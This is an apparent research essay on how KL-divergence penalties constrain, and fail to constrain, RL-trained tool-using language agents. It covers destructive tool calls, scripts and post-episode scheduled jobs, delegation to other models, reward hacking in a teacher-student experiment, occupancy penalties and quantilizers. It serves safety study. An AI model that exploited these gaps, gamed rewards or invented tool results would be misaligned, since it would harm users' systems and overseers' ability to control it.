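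Too much training on prediction can destroy an agent's ability to solve tasks. Zhang and colleagues' model solved no tasks after training only on observations, and a model that had first learned to act also solved none after further tuning on observations alone. Shrivastava and colleagues, however, continued training a capable 8B ECHO agent for 100 steps on the prediction loss alone. After they discarded episodes with malformed tool calls, its best results were 10.0 points higher on Python scripting tasks and 5.2 points higher on a mixed set of terminal tasks, but 3.9 points lower on a third set. Starting from a capable agent and training on its own episodes may have kept its behaviour intact.

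A model that predicts tool output well could write that output instead of calling the tool. The harness limits this risk by stopping the model at the end of its turn and inserting the real result. The prediction loss applies only after that point, so it trains the model to continue a tool's message, not to begin one. Implementers can strengthen this separation by excluding any tag or chat marker that opens the tool's message from the prediction loss. If the harness misses a stop signal, though, the model would probably write more convincing fake output than it would have without this training.

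A subtler failure is for the agent to assume a result in its reasoning and skip the check. The success rates are indirect evidence that this is uncommon, because the terminal tasks end with tests of the machine's actual state, which an invented result can't satisfy. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO reduced the 8B agent's average number of turns from 24.3 to 19.8 while its success rate rose, so any checks it skipped did not lower its overall success rate. But these tests don't cover what an agent claims about its work, and a failed episode with invented results is scored the same as any other failure. A direct test would compare every result the agent mentions with the harness's log, for agents trained with and without the prediction loss.

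## Which effects of an agent's actions does the KL term not constrain?

The KL term doesn't directly penalise what a command does to a machine, what a program computes or what another model writes in reply to the agent. It constrains these effects indirectly, because a small trajectory KL keeps the probability of any outcome near what it would be if the reference model had acted in the same environment. But a KL coefficient of 0.001 doesn't guarantee that the trajectory KL is small.

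### Deleting a folder can cost the same as listing it

Suppose the reference model would write a certain tool call with a probability of 0.001, and training raises that to 0.5. If the other options keep their relative probabilities, the divergence at that point is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} = 2.76 \text{ nats}.$$

With a coefficient of 0.001, a tool call that adds 2.8 nats of KL divergence receives a penalty of 0.0028. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of the text, so it is the same whether the call lists a folder or deletes it. If the reference model already writes a destructive command 30% of the time, raising that to 50% adds only 0.09 nats. An agent that opens each of 20 turns with a harmless phrase the reference model would use one time in ten adds 46 nats in total.

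*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y \mid x)/\beta}.$$

A reward advantage of $\Delta R$ therefore multiplies the odds of an output by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.001$, an advantage of 0.0069 raises the probability of the tool call from 0.001 to 0.5, and an advantage of 0.01 raises it to 0.96.

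When two outputs have equal reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. With deterministic tools, this also holds for whole trajectories. Suppose the reference model solves 20% of tasks and, in 1% of its successes, deletes a folder it should have kept. If the reward for success is 1 whether or not the folder is deleted, the optimal policy succeeds almost every time and deletes the folder in about 1% of episodes. If deleting the folder saves time and so earns a speed bonus of 0.01, the optimal policy deletes it in more than 99% of episodes.

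### Programs count only as text

An agent with a code interpreter can write a ten-line script that edits one file or ten thousand. If the reference model would set the loop's limit to 10,000 in 1% of cases, a policy that always does so adds 4.6 nats to the KL. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0046, regardless of what the script does on each pass. The operating system makes the changes when the script runs, and any output comes back as masked observation tokens. The script can also schedule a job to run after the episode, when no more tokens are added to the KL.

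An agent can sometimes produce the same effect with a lower KL by writing a program to do the work. If writing each email in full added 0.5 nats, 1,000 emails would add 500 nats. A script that fills in a template and sends it 1,000 times would add only the divergence from writing one template and a short loop.

### Text that other models write

Some tools contain language models. Dong and colleagues, for example, gave their Tool-Star agent a browser component that visits web pages, extracts the relevant content and summarises it in response to the query. If a separate, frozen model writes the summary, the summary counts as environment output and adds nothing to the trajectory KL.

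The agent can still influence what the summary contains. Suppose it asks for evidence that a treatment works, where the reference model would have asked whether it works. This wording might add 2 nats to the KL term. The one-sided summary it gets back adds nothing, even if it is 300 tokens long. The agent's answer may add nothing either, because the KL term compares the two models on the same history, and the reference model might draw the same conclusion from that summary.

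Delegation puts more of an agent's effects outside the KL term. When an agent gives instructions to a second model that has its own terminal, the agent's trajectory may include only the second model's final report, not the commands it ran. The KL term covers the instructions but not the commands. Unmasking the report wouldn't help, because the second model is frozen and its true divergence from itself is zero.

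### When the policy is its own tool

The environment terms cancel only if the environment doesn't depend on the weights being trained. They don't cancel when the policy writes its own search results, as in Fan and colleagues' self-search experiments, or when an agent calls a current copy of itself to summarise a page.

Let $S$ be the positions of the tokens that the policy wrote in its role as a tool, and $c_t$ the context in which it wrote token $t$. If the reference model would likewise call itself, the trajectory KL is

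$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t:\,m_t=1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) + \sum_{t \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\right].$$

A trainer that masks these tokens as tool output drops the second sum. If the policy had written the 850 passage tokens in the worked example, at an average divergence of 0.02 nats per token, the trainer would count 3 nats of divergence and omit the other 17.

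The mask that excludes these tokens from the KL term usually excludes them from the policy-gradient loss too, so the reward doesn't directly train the policy to produce them. The KL penalty at other positions also has some effect on them through the shared weights. The text is least constrained when a trainer stores each self-call as a separate example and applies the policy gradient to it, but computes the KL term only on the main trajectory. The reward then shapes the summaries directly, with no direct penalty for divergence. The trainer can fix this by applying the KL term to every token the policy sampled, in the context where it sampled it.

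Freezing the copy also restores the cancellation, but only until the trainer replaces the copy with a newer one. After that, the KL term compares the policy with a reference model that is given the newer copy's summaries, so the term can be small even if the original model would never have written such summaries. Notes that an agent saves for later episodes cause the same problem, because the reference model in the comparison also starts from the trained agent's notes.

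### A small trajectory KL limits changes in outcomes

Despite these gaps, the KL term still partly constrains the agent's effects. Let $Z$ be any outcome, such as whether a folder still exists a day after the episode. The environment responds to the agent's text, not its weights, so given the full trajectory, $Z$ has the same distribution under the policy and the reference model. Fujikawa and colleagues make the related point that success rates and action frequencies depend only on the distribution over trajectories.

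The chain rule can split the divergence of the pair $(\tau, Z)$ in either order:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau) + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Z \mid \tau)}_{=\,0} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Z) + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \mid Z)}_{\ge\, 0}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau)$ is the trajectory KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Z)$ is the divergence between the two models' outcome distributions, and the other two terms are average conditional divergences. It follows that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Z) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau)$, which is a case of the data-processing inequality. For an outcome that occurs with probability $q$ under the reference model and $p$ under the policy, the bound is

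$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If the reference model would cause an outcome once in a thousand episodes, a policy that causes it half the time must have a trajectory KL of at least 2.76 nats. This bound holds whether the policy uses a shell command, a script or instructions to another model, and whether or not the effect shows up in the tool output. A script can make a large change with a small KL only if the reference model was already likely enough to cause that change by some route.

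The table gives the highest probability that the bound allows for an outcome at four values of the trajectory KL.

| Probability under the reference model | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 3 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 53% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 26% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.7% | 17% | 97% |

A policy that fully controls the outcome can reach these limits by changing how often the outcome occurs and otherwise behaving like the reference model. The limits fall slowly as the outcome gets rarer. At 3 nats, the limit falls only from 53% to 17% when the outcome is a million times less likely under the reference model. Even 0.01 nats allows a one-in-a-million accident to become about 1,600 times more common. The accident would still be rare, but the increase could matter a great deal if the accident is serious.

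### What the bound requires

**A small total.** The reference model has zero divergence from itself. A policy that does at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective therefore satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\text{gain in expected reward}}{\beta}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.001, this guarantees only that the total is at most 1,000 nats. With a total of 20 nats, an outcome that the reference model would cause once in 485 million episodes can become certain. Guaranteeing a total of at most 3 nats for every possible gain in reward would require a coefficient of at least 0.33.

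Actual totals may be far below 1,000 nats, so a developer who wants to use the bound has to measure the trajectory KL. Dividing it by the number of tokens hides how large the total is. In the earlier example of a 6,000-token response, the average was only 0.02 nats per token, but the total was 120 nats, and at that level the bound rules out almost nothing. An average over tasks can also hide a large divergence on a rare task.

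The measured KL applies only to the prompts, tools and permissions used in training. If a developer trains an agent in an isolated container and then deploys it on a server with customer records, the agent will encounter histories that it rarely or never saw in training, and its divergence from the reference model on those histories may be much larger. Measuring the KL again on the server would restore the bound, but only relative to what the reference model would do with the same access.

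The KL term doesn't correct the reference model's own mistakes. If the reference model deletes the wrong folder in 2% of episodes, a policy that does the same incurs no KL penalty for it. A policy can avoid the mistake entirely with a divergence of only 0.02 nats, so the KL term hardly discourages this improvement, but the reward has to encourage it.

### Penalising the states that an agent reaches

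A different approach is to penalise divergence in the situations an agent brings about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on a policy's actions with penalties on its occupancy measure, the distribution of states, or of state and action pairs, that it visits over time. It uses these penalties against reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the reward used in training (the proxy) but does badly at what its designers wanted (the true reward).

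One experiment uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy gives insulin, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. One policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy, which is the equivalent of a reference model. The two policies' action distributions are close, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. In the tomato gridworld, a robot waters plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

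| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 |

The action penalty prevented the worst outcomes in all four settings but barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose settings. The occupancy penalty did better in all four, though only slightly for traffic. A developer who can't measure the true reward would struggle to find the best coefficient for either penalty.

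Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action divergence can't guarantee an improvement in true reward over the base policy. This is consistent with the data-processing bound, because the penalty in their theorem is a discounted average per step, while the bound uses the total. In their proof, the base policy leaves a certain state with a small probability at each step, and the harmful policy doubles that probability.

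If the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.002, the divergence is only 0.0004 nats at each step in that state. Over 1,000 steps, the expected total is 0.17 nats, and the chance of having left the state rises from 63% to 86%, close to the upper limit of 89% given by the data-processing bound. The average looks negligible because it spreads the divergence over a long episode.

An action penalty treats equally unlikely actions alike, so it penalizes small reductions in insulin that add up over hours as much as changes that cancel out. A coefficient large enough to stop the harmful drift can therefore also stop useful changes. This explains the experiments better than the difference between an average and a total, which doesn't fully explain them because a larger coefficient can make up for averaging, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried a wide range of coefficients.

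For ordinary text generation, the occupancy KL equals the total action KL when both are discounted in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this by treating all the text so far as the state, so that only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. They expect the two measures to diverge once language models use tools, but whether this happens depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the full history, including tool output, the environment terms cancel in the occupancy ratio too, and the two measures stay equal even when the tool is random. The measures can differ if many histories lead to the same state, as when the state is just the files on a disk.

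Under the second definition, a penalty could distinguish the two tool calls in the opening example. Listing a folder leaves the files unchanged, so its penalty would be zero. Deleting the folder would incur the full 2.76 nats, assuming nothing else in the episode affected it.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy divergence with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the states the trained policy visits from those the base policy visits. They train it on episodes from both policies and subtract a penalty based on its output from the reward. For a terminal agent, this would mean running the reference model in the environment throughout training and choosing which parts of the machine to record. The penalty would not cover changes outside the recorded parts. A discriminator trained on a few thousand episodes also couldn't reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million state from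 a one-in-a-hundred-thousand state.

They recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two occupancy measures. Raising an outcome from 0.001 to 0.5 gives a chi-squared divergence of 249. If the outcome starts at one in a million, the figure rises to about 250,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 2.76 to 6.2 nats. The chi-squared divergence therefore penalises rare outcomes far more heavily.

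It also comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 249, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 6.9 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. The chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions beat the KL penalty in all four settings, with 9.17 against 6.86 in the gridworld. The experiments didn't include a language-model agent with tools.

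### A reference model that imitates people

The data-processing bound compares the policy with the reference model, but a developer may want the agent to act as a trustworthy person would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting the KL divergence from a model that imitates people can't ensure this.

Part of the problem is that a policy can have a small KL divergence from a good imitator of a person and still have a large divergence from the person. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a certain folder, but a model trained to imitate that person deletes it with probability 0.001 because its data don't rule this out. The model is still a good imitator, since the divergence from the person to the model is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person,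 because the policy sometimes deletes the folder and the person never would.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that gives weight to every program that could explain its data, and more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts a person's actions, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to predicting actions that get high reward. Before the event, both programs fit the data equally well. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the longer program gets at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

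This bound doesn't grow with the length of the agent's remaining life. More training data raises it only very slowly, by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. The bound's size in practice is unclear. If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, which is large for one episode but could be small compared with a lifetime of reward. No real language model is the idealised imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

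One experiment tested part of the argument on a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a classifier's score of how positive each student reply was. Mixtral was also the reference model, but the KL limit applied only to the teacher's lines, so the reward depended entirely on text that the limit did not cover.

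Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but with a coefficient high enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. They switched to a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode and designed the policy network to enforce it.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the budget, but Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing added little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same strategy with partial success. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the unmodified Mixtral teacher in 89%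 of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of those with the 10-nat agent.

The data-processing bound still holds in this experiment. With a KL budget of 10 nats, a behaviour can become certain only if the reference model would show it at least once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent this way even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the reference model but was more than 10 nats from the people that model learned to imitate.

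In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the agent with a 20-nat budget was silent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is one of those models, a policy within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator is also within that budget of the person. But nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they couldn't test the idea.

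### Limiting how much more often any outcome occurs

An older proposal, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers", limits the ratio of probabilities itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces them as a safer alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. To illustrate the danger of such agents, the abstract describes one that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

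*When to use quantilization* defines a quantilizer with parameter $q$ as an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. With $q = 0.1$, it could sample 100 plans from a reference model and pick one at random from the ten with the highest predicted reward. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it is under the reference model. If one in a million of the reference model's plans would cause a disaster, the chance that the quantilizer picks such a plan is at most one in 100,000.

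A KL limit alone gives much weaker protection. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the base distribution, but other policies with the same divergence could cause that disaster 20% of the time. The KL limit bounds only the average log probability ratio, so it allows a very large ratio on a rare outcome.

Taylor's guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* paraphrases her optimality theorem as support for quantilization when a designer can specify a policy known to be safe, but knows only that the hidden costs of other behaviour are never negative. *When to use quantilization* considers base distributions that come from human demonstrations, and adds that the reward should account for the mistakes demonstrators often make, though the designer may forget some other failures.

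For a tool-using agent, the limit also has to cover the whole episode. If a developer applied a tenfold cap separately to each of 20 tool calls, a sequence of calls could become $10^{20}$ times as likely. Selecting among complete episodes avoids this, but the agent would have to run the candidates in a sandbox or predict their results. If it ran 100 attempts on a live machine, it couldn't undo a folder deletion made in an attempt it then rejected.
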